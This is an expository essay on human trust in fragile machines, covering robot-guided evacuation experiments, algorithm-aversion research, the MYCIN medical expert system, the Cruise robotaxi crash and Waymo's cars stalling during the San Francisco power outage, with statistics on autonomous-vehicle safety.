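It is less clear that the participants trusted the robot. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), by three of the original researchers, discusses several other explanations. Some participants explained the danger away as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. That was reasonable in a university building, since no ethics board would let researchers put volunteers in a real fire. The participants had also been told to follow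 the robot a few minutes earlier, and some may have thought they were still doing that task.

Many participants did not notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Wagner and colleagues mention earlier research in which people became passive in emergencies and accepted most instructions. They concede that a person who does not realise she has a choice is not showing trust as they define it. When asked, 81 per cent of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour.

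People can comply with a robot they do not trust. In another experiment that Wagner and colleagues describe, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

The followers arguably did nothing foolish. Smoke in the hallway they had entered by was a reason to try another way out, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. This defence does not apply to the dark room. The experiment also had no human guide for comparison. If people would also have followed a member of staff who had got lost earlier, the experiment shows something about emergencies rather than about robots.

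If participants followed the robot because they overlooked the exit sign, they relied on it without trusting it, but in a real fire they would be in as much danger as people who trusted it. The objection that they knew it was an experiment is more serious, because it gives a reason to think they would behave differently in a real fire.

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. This confirms that people readily follow a robot when an alarm sounds, but it does not settle how much an earlier failure affects their willingness to do so.

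*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a test designed to keep participants from overlooking their choice of exits. The robot tells them that they may use any exit, then has them lead it out of a building by the one they choose. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman or a fire appears. Wagner and colleagues predicted that people would tend to follow the robot anyway, but they had only begun to run the experiment.

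### The same mistake on a screen

Robinette had reason to be surprised, because simulations had given the opposite result. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. One bad robot took a roundabout route that lasted 90 seconds, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. After poor guidance, self-reported trust was 53 per cent lower, and it closely matched participants' decisions to use the robot.

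Some participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. The experimenters told others to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they found the exit in time. According to Wagner and colleagues (2018), decisions to follow the robot fell by 50 per cent after it failed once in the imagined emergency, and by 30 per cent when only the bonus was at stake. Some people in the bonus version said they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

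Time pressure alone cannot explain why people followed the robot through the smoke, since the imagined emergency also had a countdown. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they shift some of the responsibility to it. This is possible, but it fits poorly with some participants' reports that they did not feel in danger.

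A simpler difference is that people in the simulations were asked to decide. In one simulation that closely matched the smoke experiment, a robot led participants to a meeting by either a roundabout or a direct route before an emergency began. The robot then asked whether they wanted it to lead them to an exit, and far fewer accepted if it had taken the roundabout route. In the real hallway, the robot pointed without asking. A question gives people a reason to recall what the robot did earlier, whereas someone who sees it point may just start walking.

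The robot's physical presence may matter too. In an experiment by Bainbridge and others, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. Having the real robot ask its question in the smoky hallway would help to separate these explanations. If the question is what makes people more cautious, designers could easily add one, although asking it would take time in a real fire.

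### A forecast that people stopped using

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave people plenty of time and an explicit choice. They use "algorithm" for any formula or rule that produces forecasts from evidence. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. The participants used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the percentile at which the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's percentile from the same facts.

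The experiment went as follows:

1. The experimenters divided participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Another saw the model's forecasts with the true results. A third saw both, and the last skipped this stage.
2. Everyone then learned that ten further forecasts would each earn $1 if they were within five percentiles of the truth.
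3. Before making these, each participant chose whether her own forecasts or the model's would determine her pay for all ten.

Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across all five experiments, 83 per cent of people in the groups that saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better, and these groups were among the least likely to bet on it.

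Two of the other experiments used an easier task, ranking American states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, rather than their own. The last column of the table shows how strongly people's choices were associated with having seen both sets of forecasts, as opposed to never having seen the model's. These values are derived from Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical tests and range from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

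| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | Model's average error | People's average error | Strength of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 0.38 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 0.23 |
| States, own forecasts | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 0.12 |
| States, own forecasts (repeat) | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 0.15 |

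The effect was much weaker when people ranked states, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. This may be because a large advantage is easier to see, but the participants also differed. Those who ranked states took part online, while those who judged students came to a laboratory. In the smaller states experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better.

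Losing some confidence in the student model was also reasonable. If the students' true percentiles were evenly spread, someone who guessed 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average, and the model did only slightly better. People who had seen neither set of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for people who had seen both. In Lee and See's terms, their trust may have moved closer to the model's capability.

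People misjudged how they compared with the model. Their own forecasts were worse than a constant guess of 50, but seeing this barely changed their confidence in themselves, which was 2.70 in the group that had seen no results and 2.66 in the group that had seen both their own and the model's. The second group therefore had about equal confidence in the model and themselves, and people in that position mostly bet on themselves. Dzindolet's students also preferred their own answers to those of a more accurate aid.

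Pride or the pleasure of making one's own forecasts might explain some of this, particularly with only 40 cents at stake. They cannot explain all of it, because seeing the model err also made people more likely to choose a stranger's forecasts.

### Letting people change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in three experiments with similar paid choices that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

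A designer can let people adjust the model's forecasts slightly without losing much accuracy. But a slight adjustment does little to correct a forecast that is badly wrong, as one might be for a student unlike any in the model's data. Letting people adjust forecasts can therefore make them more willing to use a fragile system without making it more robust.

Correcting a system's errors can reduce people's trust in it. For *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked people to check a program that appeared to find objects in pictures. Those who redrew its misplaced boxes trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the groups thought the program was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. When the corrections were partly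 a matter of opinion, such as choosing which words best showed a paragraph's topic, correcting the program did not reduce trust.

These results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecast people chose, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of the program. Someone may prefer a program they can correct and still think less of it each time they have to correct it.

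### When a failure costs a machine its users

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the reverse of algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) reports six experiments, most of which tested how far people followed advice on matters such as how popular a song would become. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

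Much of the conflict disappears when we account for whether people had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw its results. The airline pilots who acted on a false fire warning had not yet seen that system fail. The factual reading therefore looks more plausible for people's continued use of a system than for their decision to adopt it.

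People also have to recognise the failure. In trials for the maze experiment, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not realise it had failed. An agent can keep its users through many such failures, so regulators and buyers have reason not to treat continued use as proof of robustness.

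People also compare the machine with whatever else they could use. In the maze, the alternative to a bad robot was no guide, and some people kept using the robot. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could fall back on their own judgement, which they overrated. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another adviser's. Users are therefore more likely to reject a machine after one failure if they believe they can do the job themselves.

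This helps explain the effect of expertise. In Logg and colleagues' research, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Experts may reject an agent after a failure that other users would forgive, or may never accept it at all, however robust it is.

Urgency seems to have the opposite effect when it stops people from comparing the options. The people in the smoky hallway did not behave as if they had weighed the robot's record against the exit sign. A past failure may therefore reduce people's reliance on an agent least in an emergency, when relying on it again could do the most harm. If so, the factual reading is wrong in some of the situations where the normative reading matters most.

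### How much should one failure count?

A simple rule from probability theory gives a rough standard for judging these reactions. If a machine has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, and one knows nothing else about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A robot that has guided somebody correctly once has an estimated reliability of two-thirds, and one that has gone wrong once has one of one-third. The two groups in the smoke experiment therefore had reason to judge their robots very differently, yet everyone in both groups followed the robot. If a machine has succeeded 1,000 times without failing, one failure lowers the estimate only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, and someone who abandons the machine because of it is almost certainly overreacting.

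The rule works only if the attempts are of the same kind. Suppose an agent has done 1,000 ordinary jobs without a mistake and then fails at its first exceptional one. A user who counts all the jobs together puts its chance of succeeding at the next job at 99.8 per cent, and will rely on it in the next exceptional situation. If she counts the two kinds separately, the estimate is 99.9 per cent for ordinary jobs and one-third for exceptional ones. She should keep the agent for ordinary work and do something else in exceptional situations, provided she can tell the two kinds of situation apart in time.

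The main experiments did not test whether people draw this distinction. The robot lost its way on an ordinary errand before the emergency began, and the forecasting model made ordinary errors in its usual work. The dark-room test came closest, because the robot failed during the emergency itself. People began to question the robot then, but most still did not go back to the door they knew.

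## MYCIN, the medical program that matched experts and was not adopted

Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics. It never went into routine use with patients, so physicians never had to decide whether to forgive its mistakes. In a blinded test, evaluators rated its prescriptions as highly as those of specialists, but it could fail absurdly just outside its subject. One could infer from these facts that doctors turn down a fragile program however good it is at its usual work, which would support the factual reading of the robustness claim.

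### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN dealt with bacterial infections of the blood and with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Physicians often have to prescribe for these before the laboratory identifies the organism. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) describes how the program reasoned with about 500 if-then rules based on medical experts' knowledge. Under rule 36, if an organism is rod-shaped, lives without oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

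MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining. It started from something it had to establish, looked for rules that could establish it, and then tried to establish the conditions of those rules. One of van Melle's examples runs as follows:

1. The goal is to decide which organisms need treatment. A rule says that an organism of known identity needs treatment if it is causing significant disease.
2. Another rule gives strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism is not a contaminant, meaning a stray microbe that got into the sample.
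3. A third rule gives weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is a contaminant if the sample is blood, the organism is gram-positive and someone added the enzyme penicillinase to the culture.
4. MYCIN already has the first two of these facts but not the third, so it asks the physician whether anyone added penicillinase.

A physician who wondered why a question mattered could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one step back towards the goal. After 50 or 60 questions, the program listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs and doses.

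### Adding up uncertain evidence

The strengths attached to the rules are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *X* and *Y*, MYCIN combined them by the formula

*X* + *Y* × (1 − *X*)

Rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule adds 40 per cent of the difference between 0.6 and 1.

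Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. At first MYCIN added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives an example in which eight or nine supporting rules bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 cuts the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored any result of 0.2 or less, so one opposing rule could defeat any amount of support. From about 1977 the developers divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which raises the result in this example to more than 0.99.

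The formula also turns weak evidence into high certainty quickly. Ten rules with certainty factors of 0.1 each combine to give 0.65, which is too high if all ten depend on the same underlying sign. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limitations and recommended a successor based on probability theory.

These flaws did less harm to MYCIN's prescriptions than one might expect. In 1979 two members of the team, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded all the certainty factors to 0, 0.5 or 1 and reran ten meningitis cases. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, because one drug often kills several kinds of bacteria. MYCIN could therefore tolerate errors in its numbers, but this does not mean it could cope with situations that its rules did not cover.

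### Ten patients with meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN with people in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and MYCIN prescribed treatment based on the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues also included in the comparison the treatment each patient had actually received.

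Eight outside specialists then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They judged a prescription acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most raters accepted it, out of 10 | Cases in which it missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
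| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. With ten cases, it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The specialists also disagreed with one another, so its score of 65 per cent does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin alone. The other four raters had added a second drug and marked MYCIN down for leaving it out.

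The written summaries may have helped the program, because somebody had already examined each patient and recorded the findings, which MYCIN could not do.

Five of the seven missed causes came from a case of tuberculous meningitis, which MYCIN did not miss. Yu and colleagues point out that the program never overlooks a rare disease once someone has put it into the rules. Although trained physicians missed tuberculous meningitis, it was an ordinary situation for MYCIN because the program's makers had anticipated it.

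### A patient with cholera

John McCarthy, who had defended the idea of computer psychotherapists against Weizenbaum, chose a disease that MYCIN's makers had not prepared it to treat. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) calls expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge, "brittle". They are hard to extend beyond their original scope, and they usually fail to detect their own limitations.

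If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the course ended, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and MYCIN had no rule about replacing it.

Adding one rule would fix this case, but McCarthy thought MYCIN was missing much more. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death. It went straight from the facts about a patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. In the lecture's *Common Sense Knowledge* section, he added that nobody had a convenient way to represent two processes happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

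The physician could not easily have warned the program either. MYCIN controlled the conversation and accepted only short answers to its own questions, so that it would not need to understand free English. A physician who knew the crucial fact had to wait for MYCIN to ask about it.

If a physician typed the name of a bacterium that was missing from MYCIN's dictionary, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program replied "unrecognized response". This was safe because the physician could see that MYCIN could not help. Entering the name of the cholera bacterium was more dangerous, because MYCIN recognised it and produced a prescription that looked like all its others.

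Cholera is neither meningitis nor a blood infection, so one could object that McCarthy faulted MYCIN for failing on a disease it was not built to handle. He also accepted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. His example therefore shows what MYCIN lacked better than it predicts deaths. A physician would be more likely to miss a less obvious error. New antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections after active work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, so a physician who consulted it in 1983 might have received advice that looked sensible but was five years out of date.

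### Who supplies the common sense?

McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". In a draft from the previous year, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he had concluded more generally that until programs have common sense, people must use their own to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

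Experts disagreed when McCarthy asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their microcomputers. Some would have allowed it if someone kept the program up to date. Others said the program was far from ready because it could not recognize its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second group underrated doctors because, in his view, programmers always come to think their users are idiots.

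The airline pilots who acted on a false fire warning, against their own rule, give some reason to side with the second group. Understanding a program's limits helps little if someone doesn't think of them at the right moment. Yu and colleagues also expected MYCIN to be most valuable to physicians with little experience of a particular infection. They would know that a cholera patient needs fluid, but might well miss a subtler mistake that a specialist would catch.

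After McCarthy's lecture, a questioner proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense. Asking for a second safeguard is sensible, although a patient with meningitis may be too ill to provide it. In the exchange printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any as well. He was more cautious about MYCIN than the cholera story alone suggests.

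### General knowledge as a cure

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987; longer version 1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a cure for brittleness. Under their "breadth hypothesis", to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

A program with these abilities might have handled the cholera patient better. Even without a rule for cholera, it could have used the general fact that people die if they lose too much fluid. It could also have matched the case to severe burns, which also make patients lose fluid, and applied part of the treatment for burns.

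General knowledge is also risky because it has exceptions. A program that recommended replacing lost fluid without checking the patient's kidneys could do harm, and its advice would look more sensible than two weeks of tetracycline. Broad knowledge makes a program more likely to have an answer, but the program still has to detect when that answer is only a guess.

The amount of work was a more immediate problem. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named two main limitations in building large software: its brittleness on problems its builders had not foreseen, and the labour it takes. Their project, Cyc, aimed to give a program a large body of common-sense knowledge, which took a great deal of labour before it could save any. Lenat pursued the idea for some forty years without producing a generally intelligent program. That counts against writing general knowledge down by hand, but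 it is weaker evidence on whether a program that had such knowledge would be less brittle.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers who decided to keep MYCIN out of clinics gave mostly reasons other than fragility. They thought the program would be unacceptable "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

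The first was that most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The second was that MYCIN was troublesome to use. A physician had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions, many of them just requests for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

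In Yu and colleagues' ratings, the resident's prescriptions were acceptable 45 per cent of the time and MYCIN's 65 per cent. If he had always taken its advice, he would have gained roughly one acceptable prescription for every five consultations, which would have taken two and a half to five hours in total. That may be worthwhile when the disease is meningitis, but a doctor who is already satisfied with his own prescriptions would see the time spent and no benefit.

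The developers' account has weaknesses as evidence. They never offered MYCIN to a clinic, so they were reporting what they expected physicians to do. They also had an interest in blaming the terminal rather than the program's reasoning. A few of their other reasons are closer to fragility as an explanation. MYCIN still needed rules for other infections, but two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford and money to add the rules was hard to find. The developers had also lost enthusiasm after discovering inadequacies in the design.

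Their next program, ONCOCIN, provides a partial test. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and physicians at Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Like MYCIN, it was a narrow program that followed rules, but it took only five to seven minutes and replaced a form physicians had filled in by hand. It became more popular when it began printing the notes they would otherwise have had to dictate. Even when it displayed a warning that the computer would be slow, they often kept using it.

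This suggests that convenience made much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because oncologists had helped design ONCOCIN and had told the programmers how it should respond to unusual situations, and because it was still in limited use when its developers described it. At first it lacked common sense in a small way. Physicians had to justify even slight dose changes, including those made only to fit the available pill sizes. They complained, and the programmers let them make small changes without explanation. So fragility did annoy users, but the problem arose in everyday work and the programmers could fix it.

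Fear of lawsuits is another possible explanation. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, but the developers did not give them as a reason for stopping.

### What physicians said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what they expected of computer consultants and what they would demand from them. On average, the physicians thought serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice claims, were somewhat unlikely. They rated the capabilities they might demand on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important).

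| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that made some errors, provided it performed as well as a human expert, could explain itself and interacted well. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, so it already met the first demand in the table, but it failed the second, which fits the developers' account. Low effort ranked surprisingly far down, but people answering a questionnaire may underestimate how much an hour at a terminal would bother them.

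These physicians cared more about common sense, which McCarthy found missing, than about perfect accuracy, and this gives the factual reading some support. But they may not have had his cholera patient in mind. Teach and Shortliffe took common sense to mean that a program should "seem reasonable" as it works through a problem, and a program can do that throughout its ordinary range without being able to handle cases outside it.

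Knowing more about computers seems to make people more demanding. Of the physicians surveyed, 85 had signed up for a two-day course on medical computing. Half of them answered the questions again after the course, and their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72. This is a reason to expect informed users to demand more than over-trusting ones, although the physicians who replied twice may have been the keenest.

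Shortliffe was one of MYCIN's creators, and nearly all the physicians were academics or connected with Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country. This seems more accurate than their later claim that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly.

### If MYCIN had been robust

If the developers had fixed MYCIN's brittleness and changed nothing else, it would have recommended replacing the cholera patient's fluids, but physicians would still have had to find a terminal and spend up to an hour typing. By the developers' account, physicians would have rejected it anyway. The case therefore gives the factual reading little support, but it doesn't refute that reading either, because no clinic ever had the chance to adopt MYCIN.

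On the normative reading, what MYCIN needed depends on whether the physician, who could reject any of its advice, would have noticed when a case lay outside its subject. If not, MYCIN needed either broader knowledge or a reliable way to recognise and decline unfamiliar cases. For cholera, the second would have been much easier to build, since MYCIN could have declined any infection outside the blood and the membranes around the brain.

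Keeping such a program away from patients also has a downside, though Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it was small at this hospital. The patients' own physicians missed no treatable cause in the ten cases, and most raters accepted their treatment as often as MYCIN's. But in six cases the physicians prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough, which exposed patients to needless side effects.

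## Driverless taxis in situations they rarely meet

A physician could have overruled MYCIN, but a driverless taxi has no driver to overrule it. It is an agent in the full sense, because the passenger names a destination and the software chooses every turn. Passengers can decide not to ride in it, but pedestrians and other drivers have to share the road with it.

Two American companies, Cruise and Waymo, have run driverless taxis in San Francisco. General Motors owned Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street. In December 2025 a power cut left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

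### The Cruise collision

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the collision in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. The light turned green, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

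1. About eight seconds before, she stepped into the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.
2. At 4.7 seconds before, oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to draw that conclusion.
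3. At 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her. A camera on the Cruise car recorded this, but the car did not slow down.
4. At 0.78 seconds before, she came into the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her completely. The software gave the command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.
5. A front wheel ran over her and the car stopped. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car set off again to pull over.
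6. It dragged her about 20 feet. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion, and the software responded to the spin by slowing the car to a halt, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Those descriptions are fair for the whole sequence, since few drivers ever have a person thrown into their path by another car, but it is not rare for a pedestrian to be stranded halfway across a road. Koopman points out that if the woman had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back in front of the Cruise car, and the software had not allowed for that either.

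The dragging did not depend on the unusual way the incident began. The car had hit something its software could not classify, and it moved again before anyone checked what it was. Even the engineering report written for Cruise said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The pull-over was a fallback. Engineers call its goal a "minimal risk condition", which Koopman says means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a minor side impact, after which leaving the traffic lane is sensible. Koopman also suspects that Cruise had a reason to favour moving, because people had criticised it heavily when its cars stopped and blocked the street.

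On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after. The chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

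Koopman thinks poor disclosure, rather than the collision, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop, so the company may not have lost its acceptance because of one failure in an exceptional situation. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company was meeting regulators and journalists. A regulator that had lost confidence in what Cruise told it had good reason to suspend the permits even if it thought the car was fairly safe.

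### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote employee a request for confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

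During a power outage in San Francisco, videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended the service (Mission Local, 2025). It told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

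The cars could ordinarily handle a single dark signal, and Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. The number of signals dark at the same time was exceptional. As an invented example, suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually receive two. If an outage raises this to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. Waymo could have tested one car at a thousand dark signals, one after another, without discovering this delay.

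Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in an analysis that some of the taxis in the jams were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote helpers treat each car as a separate problem.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but people will presumably also check fewer of the software's decisions. The Waymo cars had waited when they should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise car's mistake. Making either mistake rarer makes the other more common, unless the company also improves the software's ability to tell the situations apart.

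California let Waymo keep operating. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles, which covered much more than power cuts. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the rules let police cite the companies for traffic violations and let local officials keep the vehicles out of certain areas during an emergency. Keeping them out would be useful after an earthquake, when, as Axios warned, hundreds of frozen taxis could get in the way, but it would do little about cars that had already stopped in those areas.

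### A rare event, fifty times a week

By March 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Suppose that a certain situation arises once in 10,000 trips. Someone who makes two car trips a day will meet it about once in 14 years. A fleet of that size will meet it

500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 times a week.

If the software mishandles one in ten of these, it will make the same mistake about 260 times a year. The public may therefore see more failures even as the system improves. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

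Deaths are much rarer than that, which makes it hard to show that a new car causes fewer of them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *F*)ⁿ

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109. To be 95 per cent confident that a car is at least as safe as that, one needs a distance so long that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

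*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The test requires about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night about twelve and a half years. It is also harsh, because a car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is nearly the distance the calculation requires. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, and they imply about three crashes that caused either, regardless of fault. Older versions of the software also drove many of the miles.

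Injuries are common enough for a clearer answer. The table compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or was seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

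These are the company's own figures, but an outside body found a similar result for injuries. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published a study covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4 per cent more of these crashes than human drivers.

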